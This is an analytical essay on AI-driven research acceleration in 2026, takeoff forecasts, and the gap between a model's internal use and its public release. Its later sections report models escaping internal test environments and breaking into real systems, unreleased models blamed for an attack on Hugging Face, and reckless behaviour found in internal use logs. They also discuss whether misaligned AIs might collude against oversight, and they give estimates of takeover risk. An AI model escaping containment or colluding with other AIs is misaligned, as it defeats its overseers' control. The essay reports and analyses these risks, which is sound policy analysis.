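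By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that an agent workday is eight hours of running time. The ratio therefore amounts to about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. It counts time spent on useless experiments the same as time that leads to a discovery.

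Spending has the same weakness as a measure. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers each went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI must think the agents are worth a great deal, but these figures do not show how much faster its models are improving. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, code and experiments.

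OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Such uneven skills can limit the total gain. Suppose a project consists of ten hours of checks and ten hours of inference coding, and people have to do whatever the agents fail at. About 2.1 hours of checks and 7.5 hours of coding would remain, so people would finish the project in 9.6 hours instead of 20, about twice as fast. Even perfect agents for the checks would save only another two hours. This estimate assumes that people can immediately recognise which results are wrong.

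Anthropic reported that by August Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. But if the remaining work is harder than the first 26%, as OpenAI's inference coding suggests, Claude's share could rise much more slowly near the end.

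### Weaker results on judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's tests of public models. METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the estimated length of task, in the time people take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

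METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's report of the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan, was not surprised by the results.

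Designing a good test is an ordinary part of AI research, so this is direct evidence that people still have to do some of the work. However, the update covered public models, and Anthropic's researchers were also using newer ones.

### Why Patel changed his mind

In 2025, Patel argued that models could not learn on the job and that it might take many years before they could do so as well as people. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months away. He expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought this could happen as early as 2027.

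Progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel expected models to connect ideas and make discoveries in AI research. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from school competitions. By the autumn of 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields did not connect ideas and make discoveries. Now they were doing so in mathematics.

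He thinks the ability to solve well-specified problems is even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they may value a new concept more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. A model that tried thousands of training methods could therefore be extremely useful to them without inventing any theory.

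Patel gives the example of the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Several researchers had already seen the advantages of its main component, attention, which lets a network draw on the most relevant parts of a text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many advances combine existing ideas, AI could find them sooner by searching more persistently and knowing more fields.

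The example is easier to accept in hindsight, because a researcher in 2015 would have faced many other promising combinations and needed computing power to tell which ones worked. Patel made much the same point to Sutskever in 2025. AI can propose more combinations, but a company still has to choose which ones to test on its chips.

Patel still saw the same weaknesses in current models, but he changed his mind about how they would disappear. In his reply to critics, he said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. In December 2025 he had thought it very unlikely that AI without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give machines that ability. He now expects AI that is good at little besides AI research to make as much progress in one year as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects that progress to lead to general ability.

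GPT-3 and GPT-6 are about six years apart. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, the same progress would take roughly three years, so Patel's one-year forecast requires considerably more acceleration. Computing power also grew enormously during those six years, and software improvements would have to replace that growth for the same progress to happen in one year.

### Does AI research have a reliable score?

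Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part, which is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model cannot satisfy by cheating. Someone has to do this before AI can improve a score. Wu thinks it is most of the work of building human-level AI and depends on having the right data and RL environments.

Patel replied that good measures already exist. In pre-training, developers can test how well a model predicts text held out of its training data. They can also count the open mathematical problems it solves, or test it on unfamiliar video games. These measures do not depend on how the AI is built, so they would still work after automated researchers had replaced today's methods.

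He also argued that real advances show up on many measures at once, as the transformer did. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, then found them useful in many other areas. A method that improved only one score would look suspicious.

This is a good answer for much of AI research. Cheating on ten unrelated tests is harder than cheating on one, and better prediction of unseen text has been a useful guide for years. But none of Patel's tests measures whether an AI could run a company or notice that a colleague's plan will fail. METR's results also support Wu, since the models could not design a useful test themselves. For now, people may have to choose the measures while AI improves the scores, which could still make research much faster without fully automating it.

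### Would faster research keep getting faster?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. He thinks it is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He looks at each link in the feedback loop:

| Link | How Davidson changed his view |
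|---|---|
| Better AI does more research work | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research work speeds up research as a whole | Stronger, but a shortage of chips could still become a limit |
| Faster research produces better AI | Slightly stronger |

Anthropic's progress roughly doubled even though its training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strongest form of some economists' argument that research can go no faster than its scarcest input allows. He still thinks computing power could become a limit later, especially if many improvements work only in larger models. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

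In September, before METR published its assessment, three researchers described how a fast takeoff might fail. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked them to imagine that 2036 had arrived without superintelligence and to give the most likely technical reason.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that AI might become superb at every benchmark and reinforcement learning environment but never close the gap between simulation and reality. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that carry over to new tasks. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI might keep being limited by its weakest abilities, such as judgement and checking its own work. He said that people are amazed by each new model, then notice its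 faults after a month or so. He added that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, wondered how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If research stayed within the current approach, he could imagine a million copies of an AI slightly better than every human researcher failing to overcome the remaining obstacles, although many people assume they would succeed.

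Schulman's explanation fits the later evidence best. OpenAI's agents were much better at checking training runs than at inference coding, and METR found models weak at judgement. But research at Anthropic sped up despite these weaknesses, so they are better evidence about the size of the gain than about whether there will be one.

### From faster research to every other job

METR measured faster improvement on well-specified tasks, mostly with benchmarks on which Anthropic's models were close to the maximum score. It was uncertain how this improvement related to wider ability in the real world. For AI to master every job soon, it would also have to take over the rest of AI research, progress would have to accelerate greatly on existing chips, and this acceleration would have to produce a learning method that works on jobs developers cannot replay. Nobody has yet observed any of these.

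Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about how likely all this is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date was 2040. Once that happened, Kokotajlo expected AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly as research accelerated. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence that software could improve itself that far on a fixed supply of chips and real data.

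Small disagreements about several steps can produce a difference this large. If each of the three steps above has an 80% chance of happening in time, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each has a 58% chance, the chance of all three is about 20%. Neither man calculated his forecast this way, but someone can think every step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

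Paul Christiano, who made the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. In a November interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term concern is that automation will rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of work going into AI research.

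If superintelligence arrived that soon and then doubled world output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own 2018 test, because output would not first have doubled over four years. He also argues that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become impossible for people to compete with or control. Such an AI might be very good at research, hacking and planning, and learn other work as it went along, so it would not need to have practised every human job first.

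Another question raised in the interview is why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled. One possible explanation is that benchmark scores were rising faster than the models' usefulness to customers. Growth could also have slowed because prices fell, or because companies kept their best models for their own research.

Erdil made two predictions that people can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Success at unfamiliar games would be good evidence of general learning, but weaker evidence that AI could run a business, because developers can't replay a business the way they can a game.

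## 2026: How long capable models wait before release and use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got the model 42 days later, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, 63 days after that. The third part of the deployment interval, from release to routine use, takes much longer. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, most American employees still did not use AI every day.

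### Six models and their dates

| Model | First known use inside the company | Access outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Selected organisations from 7 April, no general release |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before 9 June | General release on 9 June, withdrawn on 12 June, restored on 1 July |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By 14 August | No plan to release it, as of August |
| GPT-6 Astra | August or earlier | General release in the week of 8 September |
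| OpenAI's model behind October's mathematics results | By 6 October | Still unreleased on 24 November |
| Research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof | By 20 November | Still unreleased on 24 November |

The dates for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. For each of the other five models, the company must have had the model by the date in the middle column but may have had it earlier, so the true interval may be longer.

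Anthropic spent part of even the 42 days for Mythos Preview on ordinary development, since staff started with an early version and partner organisations received a much stronger one in April. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra faster, between one and six weeks after announcing results from an early version.

### Why the models waited

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this. Anthropic chose to give the organisations that maintain important software a head start while it worked on its next general models and the safeguards they would need.

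Those safeguards shaped the June release. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 blocks tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

The US government caused the next delay. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both forms, and customers went without the models for 19 days. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, and an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare both attribute the suspension to an export-control directive.

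Lawfare also describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. The number of days this adds to a typical release is hard to estimate because government testing can run alongside a company's own, and because The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

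The models did not learn customers' work during any of these delays, yet Fable 5 was useful to some people immediately. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz described a step change, saying that the model spotted real problems in a draft and that earlier models had not been worth asking. This is one writer's impression of one kind of work, but it counts against the idea that every model needs real-world use before it is useful. A model can still be released while it is bad at jobs that people learn by doing, and that weakness would show up later as slow adoption.

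Cost is another factor that matters only after release. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An agent that read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $15, which is cheap for a task that would take an engineer a day but expensive for sorting an inbox. Mowshowitz found Fable 5 slower and more expensive than Claude Opus 4.8, and often not worth the extra time and money.

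### From release to routine use

Someone who already pays for AI can switch to a new model on the day it comes out, but firms that have not started using AI take far longer. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

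If the main obstacle were that AI can't learn on the job, firms would try it, find that it never got better at their particular work, and keep it for small tasks. The Gallup and McKinsey figures fit this fairly well. Only about three in ten employees who use AI use it daily, and much better models have not raised the share of companies that see a difference in their profits.

Models' failure to learn explains the Census figure less well, because three quarters of businesses do not use AI at all, and a firm that has never tried AI has not seen that failure for itself. Habit, privacy concerns or the lack of an obvious task are more likely reasons, though some managers may have heard about other firms' disappointments.

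Differences in AI use between industries are hard to interpret. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Their work is largely code and text, which models already handle well at release, so they have less need for a model that learns on the job. But these firms are also used to adopting new software, which could explain why so many of them use AI.

Organisational habit probably explains most of the cases where models go entirely unused, but models' inability to learn on the job probably explains more of the shallow use than habit does. Epoch AI is willing to adopt AI, yet none of the six models that Hong tested on its work met the standard it expects of employees. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving similar firms the same model, helping some of them reorganise their work, and giving others a version that keeps what it learns.

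### What developers learn before the public sees a model

A developer's own staff can use a model long before other firms have reorganised around it. By 7 April, Anthropic had six weeks of staff reports on Mythos Preview and had run automated checks on records of its use. The company had found rare but serious cases of reckless behaviour and problems in its own safety processes. It had also collected examples of the model falling short of the company's scientists and engineers in research work. A company can use such findings to improve its next model even if it never trains on the records.

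Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite internal deployment. It is real-world experience, but the developer gets it without customers.

AI's benefit to research seems to have grown quickly. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend but that AI's help with research had not caused them. By October, METR attributed about 80% of a roughly doubled pace of improvement to AI. The comparison is loose because the two judgements rest on different evidence, but both organisations had access to internal data.

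Outsiders learn about these models late and in little detail. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report. The model appeared more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the risk report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

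*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics.

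These accounts are anonymous and include no test scores, so they do not show how large the gap is. But the Riemann proof and the hundreds of other mathematical results are public, and they leave little doubt that some unreleased models are very strong. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

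In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies needed to slow down, although he considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had taken or promised several steps that affect different parts of the interval:

| Step | What it delays |
|---|---|
| Moving the pretraining of the next model from November to January | The existence of a new model |
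| Limiting staff use of one frontier model during further testing | Internal deployment |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | AI's help in building its successors |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Public use |

Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if its safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the 14-day wait is an experiment and covers only research meant to make future models more capable. In February, Anthropic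 had reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff could use it widely, its first such review.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on AI progress as a whole looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods during the delay, and the training run can use those improvements when it starts.

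A repeated waiting period would do more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated its effect, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff. The table gives the estimated delay to three milestones if developers kept up the wait throughout takeoff:

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
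|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

Amodei proposed the longer wait of 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

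A wait delays research by less than its own length because research continues with the previous model. Suppose people assisted by the old model work three times as fast as people alone, and the new model would raise this to four times. During a 14-day wait, they complete 42 days' worth of unaided research instead of 56. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 14 days' worth in three and a half days. These delays add up, however, because every new model has to wait, and each also arrives later than it would have without the earlier waits.

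The wait would also matter more as progress accelerated. If a company produced a better model every week, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers two models behind. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule would add a fixed delay to AI research, similar to the delay in other work that depends on feedback from the outside world. The delay would be less severe in AI research because the old model keeps working during the wait.

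Critics wanted much more. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought Anthropic was doing more than delaying, because it was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

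### Can gradual release warn the public?

Narayanan hoped defences would grow alongside weak models. He argued in 2025 that a measure that keeps dangerous AI out completely may fail all at once, leaving people to face a strong model with no practice. He also thought people who expect no warning are in a difficult position when they ask for costly precautions, like someone who warns that aliens might land tomorrow.

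Public use helps outsiders judge a model. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* could compare that conclusion with other evidence, including impressions of the model formed during its public use. METR would have had no such impressions of Model 2.

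The release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations also supports a version of Narayanan's argument, because organisations that maintain widely used software could look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable model. That head start required Anthropic to delay general release, so it is evidence for releasing a model in stages, starting with defenders, more than for letting it spread freely.

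Cotra doubted that defences would keep up. If AI systems are misaligned, they may cooperate with one another, in which case people could not rely on some of them to keep the others in check.

Several events in 2026 strengthened Cotra's other worry, that the public would have little to react to until late. Models released to the general public now have safeguards that block some of their most dangerous abilities. Someone who tries Fable 5 learns a lot about how well it writes and programs, but much less about how well the underlying model could attack a network. Published test results can provide some of the missing information, if people read and believe them.

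Models can also cause harm before release. Mills says unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that over the summer, models from several companies escaped their internal test environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing an objective. These incidents warned the public by accident rather than through a planned release.

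The public also misses more progress during a wait of the same length when AI improves faster. The public waited 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. At the pace of 2024 and most of 2025, AI makes about three and a half months of progress in that time. At twice that pace, it makes seven months' worth, and at ten times that pace, almost three years' worth. Gradual release could therefore give useful warning early in a takeoff and very little later on, even if companies never lengthened the wait. Anthropic's release pause widens the gap between internal and public models if staff keep using the models, whereas its 14-day wait and training delay slow internal work too.

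Outsiders could instead watch internal deployment. Narayanan supported this in 2025, saying that transparency about companies' own use of AI could make change more continuous and was a much lighter measure than restricting open models. Reed, by contrast, thinks internal deployment already gets too much attention in policy. According to Johnson, Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what an employee has. Amodei wants the law to require such access, along with a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally.

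Evaluators inside a company can warn the public only about what they are free to publish, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research. Warnings can also come after a model is already in use. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, which runs to more than 200 pages, on the day partners got access, six weeks after its own staff had started using the model.
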